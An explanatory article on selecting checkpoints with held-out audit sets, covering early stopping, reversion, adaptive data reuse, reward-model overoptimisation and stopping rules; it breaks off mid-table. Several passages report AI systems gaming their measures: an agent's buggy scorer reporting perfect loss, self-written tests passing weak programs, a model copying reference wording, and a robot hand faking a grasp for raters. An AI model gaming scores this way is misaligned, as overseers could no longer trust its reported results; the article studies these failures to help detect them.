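# Selecting checkpoints with a held-out audit set: early stopping, reversion and the cost of reusing test data

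## What an audit set is and how a development loop uses it

In machine learning, an audit set is held-out data that developers check periodically during a long run of improvements to decide when to stop, which saved state to go back to, or which one to keep at the end. A different score, measured on different data, guides the run itself. For decades, neural-network practitioners have trained on one part of the data, checked the error on another part every few passes, and kept the weights from just before that error began to rise. Developers now use the same method for runs in which an AI agent (a language model that writes and executes code on its own) improves a program, a prompt or a training recipe.

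In a well-known example from early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work for two days on the training of a small language model (Fortune, 2026). The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster. The same changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%.

In a smaller run of the same kind, an agent has a training script and a budget of 200 edits. At each step it changes the script, trains a small model with it, and measures the model's accuracy on a fixed batch of questions. The agent keeps the edit if accuracy rises and undoes it otherwise. Accuracy on that batch is the search score, the measurement that the loop optimises at every step. A checkpoint is the script after any number of edits, saved in a form that the loop can restore. For code, a commit in version control is enough. For weight training, a checkpoint is a file of weights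 plus whatever else the run needs to resume.

After 200 attempts, some of the surviving edits will have raised the score only because they happen to suit those questions. This is overfitting, a gain on the data used in development that does not carry over to new data from the same source. A model can overfit the examples it trains on, and a series of edits can also overfit the questions used to compute the search score, even though the model never trains on those questions.

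Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, ran almost exactly this loop, starting from Karpathy's open-source code. The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth into one. In three separate runs of 201 to 232 experiments, an agent edited a single script and kept each change that lowered the forecast error for 2000 to 2016. The final scripts had errors 0.86, 0.51 and 0.81 times that of a simple average of the forecasts. Shin then assembled data for 2017 to 2025, which had not been in the agent's workspace, and scored each script on it once. The ratios rose to 0.95, 0.81 and 1.09, so the third script did worse than the simple average. It still did not beat the average when the pandemic quarters of 2020 were left out. Overfitting may not explain the whole reversal, because 36 quarters is a small sample and the economy may have behaved differently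 in the later period.

### Four roles for data

Careful developers divide their data into four parts by use. The model learns its weights from the training data. The search data produce the search score, which the development loop optimises at each step. Developers read the audit set only to stop, revert or choose a checkpoint, and the loop does not optimise against it at each step. They leave the final test set closed until they have made every choice, then read it once to estimate how good the chosen checkpoint is.

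A development loop needs a final test set as well as an audit set, even though the search optimises neither, because choosing a winner by its audit score tends to make that score an overestimate. In *Strategist*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with an agent that writes reasoning procedures for other language models, over ten rounds of five candidates each. The winner is chosen mainly by its lead over a baseline on an audit set of up to 100 questions that the agent never sees. Across 30 benchmarks, the winners led the baseline by 4.3 points on the audit set but by only 0.7 points on a separate test set of 200 questions. The baseline's own accuracy differed by only half a point between the two sets, so a difference in difficulty explains little of the gap. Most of it is selection bias, since the candidate with the highest of many noisy scores probably benefited from some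 luck.

Shin's study had search data and a final test set but no audit set. After the third script failed, Shin could have gone back through its log for an earlier script that did better on the final test set, the 2017–2025 data. That would have turned the final test set into an audit set and left no untouched data for judging the replacement. Some loops combine these roles from the start. *MAGNET*, a system for automated model building, uses one evaluation set to find errors, select models and decide when to stop. *MAGNET* (2026) warns of overfitting to that set and advises keeping a separate one for the final report.

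The literature uses different names for these roles, and sometimes the same name for different roles. "Validation" is the most ambiguous term. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, reviewed 201 papers on deep learning for medical imaging. The word meant tuning a model in 118 of them, testing the finished model in 74, and both in 9. Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, found that testing and validation were still commonly confused. "Holdout" is nearly as ambiguous. Shin's holdout is data that the researcher scores once, after the search, whereas Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, study a holdout that analysts consult repeatedly.

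Recent papers on agents still use different names for data kept out of development. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), whose agents enter data-science competitions, calls data that play no part in the search "val". *Weight Coding* (2026), in which agents directly edit the weights of a large recommender system, divides its data by day and reserves the term "held-out" for days that "never guide iteration".

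| Work | Search data | Audit set | Final test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | training, validation | hidden | test |
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues | search | val | test |
| *Weight Coding* | dev days | filter days | held-out days |
| Shin | search sample | none | holdout |

### The audited loop

With an audit set in place, the 200-edit run looks like this:

1. Save the starting script as checkpoint 0, read it on the audit set, and record it as the best so far.
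2. Let the agent propose an edit and compute the search score. Keep the edit if the score rises; otherwise undo it.
3. After every *k* edits, save a checkpoint and read it on the audit set. If the reading beats the record, this checkpoint becomes the new best.
4. Continue from the current script, or stop, or restore the best checkpoint and carry on from there.
5. When the run is over, return one checkpoint and read it once on the final test set.

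*HarnessEvolve* (2026) describes a loop like this for improving an agent's instructions and tools. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training tasks), the loop evaluates every stored snapshot on a validation set and selects the best. It stops after a fixed number of epochs without a gain, and only then uses the test set.

Authors use "revert" and "rollback" for two different events in such loops. One is undoing an edit because the search score failed to rise, which is an ordinary part of searching. Shin's agent did this more than 150 times in each run. The other, reversion in the stricter sense, is restoring an earlier checkpoint because of an audit reading, which can discard dozens of edits that had raised the search score.

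According to *PACE* (2026), self-improving agents almost always keep a change if it scores higher on a small held-out set. Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) formalise this rule in *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*. If θ is the current state, θ′ the proposed one and *L* the accuracy on the held-out set, the loop moves to θ′ when *L*(θ′) > *L*(θ) and otherwise stays at θ. The held-out set is usually called a validation set, but using it to judge every proposal means the loop is optimising accuracy on it. The set therefore serves as search data, and auditing the loop requires another set.

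### Four policies on one set of scores

Suppose the developers measure the score on the audit set every 40 edits. The percentage scores below are invented, and chosen so that four common policies give different results. The lower two rows show a second path, which the loop takes only if it goes back to checkpoint 40 after the disappointing score at checkpoint 80.

| Edits so far | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
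|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search score, first path | 60 | 68 | 74 | 79 | 83 | 86 |
| Audit reading, first path | 60 | 66 | 64 | 69 | 67 | 63 |
| Search score, second path | – | – | – | 73 | 78 | 81 |
| Audit reading, second path | – | – | – | 68 | 71 | 70 |

Unchecked search uses only the search score until the budget runs out, then returns checkpoint 200, which has a search score of 86. That script would have scored 63 on the audit set, barely above the starting point, but nobody checks. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) uses this kind of loop. It returns the version with the best training score and then runs a single final evaluation.

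End selection also completes all 200 edits. The developers then compare the six audit readings on the first path and return checkpoint 120, which has a reading of 69.

Early stopping ends the run when the audit readings stop improving. Under the simplest rule, stopping at the first fall, the run ends at edit 80 and returns checkpoint 40, which scored 66. That saves 120 edits but misses the recovery at edit 120. In *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software built up a knowledge base in rounds. Validation accuracy reached 88% in the second round and dropped to 80% in the third, so the loop removed the third round's 52 new entries and froze the knowledge base. This counts as early stopping despite the rollback, because no further search started from the restored state.

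With reversion, the loop returns to checkpoint 40 when the score falls at edit 80, and the remaining 120 edits build on that checkpoint's script. The run returns checkpoint 160 from this second path, which has a score of 71.

| Policy | Edits run | Audit readings | Returns | Audit reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked search | 200 | 0 | checkpoint 200 | 63 (never taken) |
| End selection | 200 | 6 | checkpoint 120 | 69 |
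| Early stopping | 80 | 3 | checkpoint 40 | 66 |
| Reversion | 200 | 6 | checkpoint 160, second path | 71 |

Reversion wins in this example only because the invented second path is a good one. That path could as easily have led nowhere, and then end selection would have won. A fall from 66 to 64 is also a weak reason to abandon 40 edits. In some runs in *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), the agent stays frozen, so two successive readings on the same 20 validation tasks measure the same agent twice. One such pair went from 60% to 45% and another from 55% to 30%. Practical stopping rules therefore require more evidence than one bad reading, and they can also treat when to stop and which state to return as separate decisions. In one run by Yin and colleagues, the procedure stopped at round 4 of a possible 40 and returned the state from round 1.

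### Whether the readings feed back into the search

End selection and reversion use the same audit set and, in the example, the same number of readings, but they are statistically quite different.

In end selection, the agent would have proposed the same 200 edits whatever the audit set contained. The developers could have fixed the six checkpoints and collected the audit data a month later. They can also take audit readings during the search, as long as nothing in the search responds to them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system evaluates each candidate on both the search data and the audit data, but hides the audit scores from the agents and from the process that picks which candidates to develop further. The candidates are then independent of the audit data, which Dwork and colleagues call the easy case, and the only distortion left to allow for comes from taking the best of several noisy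 readings.

Reversion breaks that independence. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, give the general form. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the candidates and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on their readings, then

*f*ₜ = A(*f*₁, *R*₁, …, *f*ₜ₋₁, *R*ₜ₋₁),

where A stands for whatever method produces the next candidate. In end selection the *R* terms drop out of the formula. In reversion they stay, since the reading at edit 80 determines which script the agent is editing at 81. The later candidates are partly a product of the audit data, and the loop goes on to read them on those same data. This is adaptive reuse.

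Hiding the audit readings from the agent does not stop them from influencing its search. Suppose the agent never sees the readings of 66 and 64, and finds only that its script has gone back to an earlier version. It can still infer that the last 40 edits did not help on the audit set, which is one bit of information. If it keeps a log, it can avoid that direction from then on. Even an agent with no memory continues from a starting point selected using the audit data. In the example, four readings come before further search (after 40, 80, 120 and 160 edits), and each leads the loop either to continue or to restore. The audit data therefore determine which of 2⁴ = 16 possible searches takes place. With such a decision after every edit, there would be 2¹⁹⁹ possible searches.

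Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, build their analysis on this count of possible histories. They distinguish three ways a loop can accept a change that isn't a real improvement. It may pick the luckiest of several candidates, it may run so many comparisons that one gives a wrong result, or its later candidates may adapt to earlier outcomes. The first two can happen even with fresh evaluation data in every round. The third happens only when data is reused, and Sun and colleagues point out that accept-or-reject decisions are enough to cause it. *VACE* (2026) acknowledges the same risk in a working system that alternates between training a model and revising the instructions around it. When one revision lowered validation accuracy from 60% to 49%, the loop rejected it and continued training with the old instructions. The rejection was probably right,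 but it meant that the validation set had influenced everything the model learned next.

Early stopping falls between the two. It changes how many edits the agent makes but not their content, so an unchecked search would also have produced every checkpoint the developers can choose from. Dwork and colleagues nonetheless list "checking a stopping condition" among the ways analysts reuse a holdout adaptively, and over a whole project they have a point. If a developer notices that the run stopped at edit 80, changes the agent's instructions and starts again, information from the audit set influences the second run. End selection also creates feedback once somebody uses the winning checkpoint's audit reading to plan the next search.

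## Why a search can get worse while its own score rises

In the 200-edit example, the search score kept rising after the audit reading had peaked. Luck can cause this, if many edits survived because they happened to suit the search questions. Proxy divergence can also cause it: the search score tracks quality at first but keeps rising after quality has stalled or begun to fall. The third possible cause is a fault in the scorer, the code or judge that computes the score. Developers need to know which cause is responsible, because an audit set that reveals lucky edits can be useless for detecting a faulty judge.

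### Lucky scores that survive selection

Suppose each edit changes whether the model is right on about 9 questions in 100 and makes the script a tenth of a point worse. On a batch of 100 questions, the measured change then has a standard deviation of about 3 points. This is so much larger than the true effect that 49% of the edits appear to help. A loop that draws fresh questions for every comparison and keeps whichever version scores higher will accept about 97 of 200 edits. The accepted edits have an average measured gain of 2.4 points each, but together they make the script almost 10 points worse.

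Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, prove that if all proposals are equally harmful, true quality falls in each round, on average, by the harm of one edit times the probability of accepting it, even though every accepted edit shows a measured gain. Harmful proposals are common in practice. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, and scored every rewrite on 600 questions that the loop did not use. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were better than the version they would have replaced.

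Most loops reuse one batch of questions, so a script that won by luck keeps its inflated score in the next comparison, and a challenger must exceed that score to replace it. Hu and Tang suggest that this makes the loop more conservative, though it may also keep an overrated script in place. They did not isolate the mechanism. In their pre-registered runs, the final search score exceeded accuracy on the outside questions by 13 to 20 points when the batch had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A decline in true accuracy seen in exploratory runs did not recur. On a reused batch, luck therefore seems more likely to inflate the search score than to cause a steep fall in true accuracy.

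If an agent scores each candidate on a different random split of the data, a weak candidate can also win because it got a favourable split. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the late decline of their competition agents to this kind of noise. The decline disappeared when they scored every candidate on the same hidden data.

An audit set needs only fresh questions to guard against checkpoints that scored well by luck. It can use the same scoring method as the search, because luck on one sample of questions does not carry over to another.

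### Proxy divergence

A search score is usually a proxy, an easily obtained measurement that stands in for what the developers want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against such a proxy for too long. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used the labels to train and test smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score, which served as the true reward.

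Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights so that answers the proxy scores highly become more likely. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, meaning the language model before optimisation. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the optimised model's answers, where π(*y*) is the optimised model's probability of giving answer *y* and π₀(*y*) is the starting model's. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

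With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the true reward *R*:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling,

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b*·log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

*R* is the average gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score, and log is the natural logarithm. The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. A larger *a* means moving away from the starting policy brings more true reward, while a larger *b* means the proxy's errors reduce that gain sooner. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so they allowed more optimisation before the true reward fell.

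### Where the true reward peaks

The peak of each curve is the point an audit tries to find. It lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n* sampling, *R* = *ad* − *bd*², so the slope is *a* − 2*bd* and the peak is at

*d* = *a*/(2*b*).

The gain there is *a*²/(4*b*), and at twice that distance it has shrunk to nothing. (A caption in Gao and colleagues' appendix gives *a*/(2*b*) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

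For reinforcement learning, *R* = *ad* − *bd*·log *d*. The slope is *a* − *b*·log *d* − *b*, which is zero when log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, so the peak is at

*d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1).

The gain there is *b* times that distance.

Take invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4 for a reinforcement-learning run. The peak is at *d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, with a true gain of about 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If *d* rises by 1 every 100 steps, the run looks like this:

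| Training step | 200 | 400 | 448 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 2 | 4 | 4.48 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| True gain | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 0.79 |

If no audit stops it, a run of 1,000 steps loses more than half of its peak gain. Selecting a checkpoint from accurate audit readings every 200 steps would give step 400, which is within about 0.01 of the peak. The curve is flat near the top, so a checkpoint can miss the exact peak and still be almost as good. Noisy readings might fail to separate step 400 from step 600, but choosing step 600 by mistake would lose only 0.08.

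Best-of-*n* sampling can go too far in the same way. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. Choosing among 22,000 answers reduces the gain to 0.75.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable because it cannot hold close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. Both formulas describe averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much less regular. For "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) and the gold model far lower (−0.34). The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold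 model scored it above the sponge, at 0.55, so this stand-in for human judgement evidently has faults too.

### Why noise alone does not bend the curve

Random error in the proxy would not explain a fall like this one. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score *x*, the average true reward is then

*x* · Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

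The expected true score of an answer with proxy score *x* is less than *x*, but it still increases with *x*. Picking answers with higher proxy scores therefore keeps yielding better answers, though they improve by less than their proxy scores do. Luck does more damage in an editing loop than in best-of-*n* sampling. In best-of-*n* sampling, the alternative to a lucky answer is another draw from the same model, whereas the alternative to a lucky edit is the current script, which the average edit makes worse.

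Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. The optimiser then moves steadily towards the answers the proxy scores least accurately.

Developers sometimes try to prevent this by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence. It made the run settle earlier, much as early stopping would, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

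### What later work has added

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. When the proxy is trained on *M* comparisons, the highest attainable true gain grows like √(log *M*), and the KL divergence that the proxy can safely support grows like log *M*. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the safe divergence and raises the attainable gain by about 40%. Experiments with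 600 to 300,000 comparisons fit the rule well, though for the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fits almost equally well. The experiments used best-of-*n* sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

Held-out accuracy can start to fall very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal reasoning model through 476 training steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. An audit that started at step 100 would have missed the better checkpoints.

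Not every proxy produces a single peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery as other possible shapes. It also describes a search over prompts in which one change raised the score for how well the model's explanations matched the reference, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the model had begun to copy the expected wording, and the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

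### Faults in the scorer

Sometimes the score does not measure quality even at the start. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether the person called it a tie. The score was log-loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred, so lower is better. A model that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 1.10, and a model must be completely certain of the right outcome every time to score 0.

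An agent wrote both the model and the code that scored it. The data had one column for each outcome, and the agent's code turned each row into a single label. A comment in the code described the labels as 0, 1 and 2, but they were actually column names, such as "winner_model_a". The agent then called a standard log-loss function with the integers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. Because none of the names matched an integer, the function would return 0.0 for any predictions instead of reporting an error. Hambardzumyan and colleagues show this with three rows that all receive the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The function returned 0.0 for these rows, but the correct log-loss is 1.20.

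The search accepted a perfect log-loss of 0.0 and kept an unremarkable model as its best candidate. No later candidate could beat that score, since log-loss cannot go below zero. A better model with correct scoring code would have scored far worse and been rejected. Fresh data would not have exposed the bug, because the same code returns 0.0 on any sample, but a separate scoring program would have exposed it the first time it scored the model.

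Agents that write their own tests can get a similar result without any such bug. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, had language models write programs to play Atari games and tests to judge them. Each model could revise both over ten rounds. The researchers measured the real game score separately, under conditions the model could not see. In one run of Breakout, the score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout. Across 35 combinations of model and game, every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, yet 15 played worse than random moves. This can happen without cheating, because a model can make the same mistaken assumption in both the program and its tests.

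### The audit's errors must be independent of the search score's

An audit catches only errors that it does not share with the search score. Whether it needs new questions, a new scorer or both therefore depends on the cause:

| Cause of the misleading score | New questions, same scorer | Same questions, independent scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky scores | exposes it | misses edits that suit those questions |
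| Proxy divergence | misses it | exposes it |
| Fault in the scorer | usually misses it | exposes it |

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric Dropout* that new questions help little when the judge is the problem. They trained a model to answer medical questions, using a cheap language model to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this training judge and a stronger judge from another model family graded the same answers to questions from a different benchmark. The score from the training judge climbed to 72%, while the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. A developer who audited with new questions but kept the training judge would have seen steady progress and continued training.

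An independent audit judge that underrates every checkpoint by the same amount can still identify the best one, because the ranking doesn't change. Errors that grow as the search proceeds are more harmful. Suppose true quality falls by 4 points during a run while the search judge's error grows by 12, so the search score rises by 8. If the audit judge shares half of that growing error, its score changes by −4 + 6 = +2, and the decline looks like an improvement. The audit score falls only if the audit judge shares less than a third of the error.

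Using a different model as the judge does not guarantee independence. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop in which one model writes questions and answers from source documents and another learns to solve them. The loop treats agreement between the two as a sign of correctness. Between the first and third rounds, the share of cases in which both gave the same wrong answer rose from 0.4% to 6.1% with 4-billion-parameter models and from 0.3% to 8.8% with 9-billion-parameter models. The researchers then rescored a fixed set of questions with separate solvers. When those solvers had trained on material from the same documents, false agreement was still 6.4% and 8.7%. When they had never trained on those documents, it was 0.4% and 0.1%.

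Human raters can also make the same errors as a search score. Gao and colleagues note that raters may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the same raters judge the audit set from the same camera angle, the trick will fool them again.

Guo and colleagues put a lower bound on the mistakes of any acceptance test that uses only evidence the agent can see. If α is the chance of rejecting a sound candidate and β the chance of accepting a worse one, then

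α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently sound and worse candidates look in that evidence, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). At TV = 0.1 the two error rates add up to at least 0.9, and tossing a coin gives 1. Outside evidence can lower the bound only if it helps to tell the two kinds of candidate apart. Guo and colleagues' own hidden audit did not always do so. In one run it preferred a new Breakout program to the old one, by 14.2 to 12.7, although the score in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

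## Rules for deciding when to stop and which checkpoint to restore

Stopping at the first fall in the audit readings made the 200-edit run miss its recovery at edit 120. Prechelt's 1998 handbook chapter, *Early Stopping*, shows how poorly this rule suits a real error curve. As a small neural network learned to classify glass samples, its error on the audit set went through 16 local minima before serious overfitting began at about epoch 400. The first deep minimum came at epoch 45 and the lowest at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping just after epoch 45, and lowered the error by 1.1%.

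### Three criteria from neural-network training

Prechelt compared three kinds of stopping rule. The first depends on how far the error has risen above its lowest value so far. Let *E*(*t*) be the audit error after epoch *t*, and *B*(*t*) the lowest audit error up to then. The generalisation loss, in percent, is

GL(*t*) = 100 · (*E*(*t*)/*B*(*t*) − 1),

and training stops once it exceeds a chosen threshold. In the 200-edit example, audit accuracy fell from 66% to 64% at edit 80. The error therefore rose from 34% to 36%, a generalisation loss of 5.9. A threshold of 5 would have ended the run there, while a threshold of 10 would have let it continue past the peak at edit 120 to the final reading. The same two-point fall counts for much more when the model is accurate: a drop from 90% to 88% is a generalisation loss of 20.

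The second kind of rule assumes that a rise in audit error is more likely to be temporary while the training error is still falling quickly. It divides the generalisation loss by the training progress,

*P*(*t*) = 1000 · (average training error / lowest training error − 1),

where both errors come from the last five epochs. Training stops when GL/*P*, the progress quotient, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the generalisation loss is 4. If the average training error is 5% above the lowest, *P* is 50 and the quotient is only 0.08. Once the average is just 0.1% above the lowest, *P* is 1 and the quotient is 4, which exceeds every threshold that Prechelt tried.

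The third kind of rule stops training when the audit error has risen for *s* readings in a row, taken five epochs apart, regardless of the size of each rise. All three kinds restore the checkpoint with the lowest audit error, which is usually not the last one.

Prechelt trained networks 1,296 times on 12 problems and recorded where each of 14 versions of these rules would have stopped. The table shows six of those versions. Training time and test error are relative to the rule that stops at a generalisation loss of 2. The last column gives the share of runs in which a rule reached the lowest audit error of all 14.

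| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest audit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rises in a row | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| Generalisation loss above 2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| 4 rises in a row | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| Generalisation loss above 5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| Progress quotient above 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| 8 rises in a row | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Compared with the fastest rule, the slowest ones cut test error by about 4% but took about four times as long. Prechelt therefore recommended fast rules unless a gain of that size is worth the extra time. The differences between the three kinds of rule were small. Generalisation loss worked best for training several networks and keeping the best one, while counting rises gave better average results from a single run. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, found much the same pattern in subsets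 of the data, except that the progress quotient gave the best trade-off between training time and test error for very small networks.

These networks had at most 32 hidden units, and each reading took almost no compute. The fourfold trade-off is unlikely to carry over to a loop in which an agent rewrites code, but waiting longer probably still tends to yield a slightly better checkpoint for much more compute.

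### Patience and minimum gain

Many developers now use a simpler rule that stops a run after a set number of readings without a new best, a number called patience. One criterion in JuliaHub's software documentation stops a run six readings after the lowest loss by default. This rule can stop a run that Prechelt's third rule would let continue. For example, if accuracy falls by two points, recovers by one and falls by two again, the error never rises twice in a row, even though accuracy is declining overall.

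A second setting, the minimum gain, determines what counts as a new best. If it is 2 points, a reading must beat the previous best by at least 2 points to replace it and restart the count. The invented sequence below shows how the two settings interact. The true quality, which the developers can't see, peaks at checkpoints 7 and 8, and the readings differ from it by up to 3 points.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
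|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit reading | 60 | 65 | 63 | 66 | 65 | 67 | 71 | 68 | 72 | 67 | 65 | 66 |
| True quality | 60 | 63 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 66 | 64 |

| Patience | Minimum gain | Stops at | Returns | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 | 2 | 63 |
| 2 | none | 11 | 9 | 69 |
| 2 | 2 points | 4 | 2 | 63 |
| 4 | 2 points | 11 | 7 | 70 |

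With a patience of 1, the run ends at the first dip and loses 7 points of possible quality. A patience of 2 gets it past every dip before the peak. Adding a minimum gain of 2 points makes the run stop before the peak again, because the reading of 66 at checkpoint 4 beats the record of 65 by only one point and so doesn't restart the count. With a patience of 4 and the same minimum gain, the run lasts long enough for checkpoint 6 to beat the old record by 2 points, and it continues to the peak. The minimum gain now helps, because the lucky 72 at checkpoint 9 is only one point above 71 and so doesn't replace checkpoint 7, which is better.

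A large minimum gain therefore needs a long patience. If developers expect half a point of progress between readings and require a gain of 2 points, they should wait at least four readings, and longer if the readings are noisy. With reversion, the same settings can trigger a return to the record checkpoint instead of ending the run.

### Betting that proposals no longer help

Patience uses only each checkpoint's total score. Yin and colleagues use the individual answers, which hold more information, and they look at every proposal, including those the loop rejects. The validation set in their loop is search data, so their stopping rule needs no extra evaluations but does not measure quality independently.

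In round *t*, the loop compares the current state with a proposed one on the same *n* questions. For each question, *X* is +1 if the proposal repairs a wrong answer, −1 if it breaks a right one and 0 if nothing changes. The average of *X* is the proposal's gain in accuracy. The developers choose ε, the smallest expected gain that makes another round worthwhile, usually 0.01, or one point. The procedure then bets that proposals have fallen below this level. Starting with a wealth of 1, it multiplies the wealth by

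1 + λ(ε − *X*)

for every question in every round, where λ is the size of the bet and is at most 0.5. With λ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, a repaired answer multiplies the wealth by 0.604, a broken one by 1.404 and an unchanged one by 1.004. High wealth is evidence that proposals no longer help enough.

Large early gains would ruin a bettor who started in round 1, and it could take many bad rounds to recover. The procedure therefore starts a fresh process with a wealth of 1 in every round and keeps the old ones going. It raises an alarm when any of them reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for the usual δ = 0.05. Here is an invented run with 200 questions and λ = 0.4:

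| Round | Repaired | Broken | Wealth since round 1 | Wealth since round 2 | Wealth since round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 4 | 0.00004 | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 0.0002 | 5.1 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.0009 | 21.5 | 4.3 |

The process that started in round 2 raises the alarm in round 3. Its starting round is also the estimated change point, when proposals stopped being worthwhile. The procedure returns the state from just before that point, here the state after round 1. In the main experiments, Yin and colleagues adapt λ to the results of earlier rounds. They also test an average of three processes with fixed bets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which gave the same change points but raised alarms up to four rounds later.

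### What δ = 0.05 guarantees

With δ set to 0.05, more than 5% of runs may stop prematurely. While proposals remain worthwhile, each process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and raising a false alarm, but a new process starts every round. The upper bound on the chance of a premature stop is therefore 20% over the first four rounds, and from round 20 onwards it is at least 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

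The guarantee that Yin and colleagues prove is about the average wait. The largest wealth can't exceed the sum of all the wealths. While proposals remain worthwhile, each process has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the expected sum is at most the expected number of rounds. At an alarm, the largest wealth is at least 1/δ. It follows that

1/δ ≤ expected largest wealth at the alarm ≤ expected number of rounds until the alarm.

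With δ = 0.05, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 rounds, which is modest protection for a run of 40 rounds. If each round had a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, 87% of such runs would have at least one. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over the whole run, developers could divide δ by 40, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 800.

### Results on five benchmarks

Yin and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on SkillOpt, a system that repeatedly edits a document of instructions for a language model. The table compares the state their procedure returned with the one SkillOpt selected after its full budget, with DeepSeek V4 Flash and on test questions that neither method had used.

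| Benchmark | Validation questions | Alarm | Tokens saved | Test accuracy, returned | Test accuracy, full run | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
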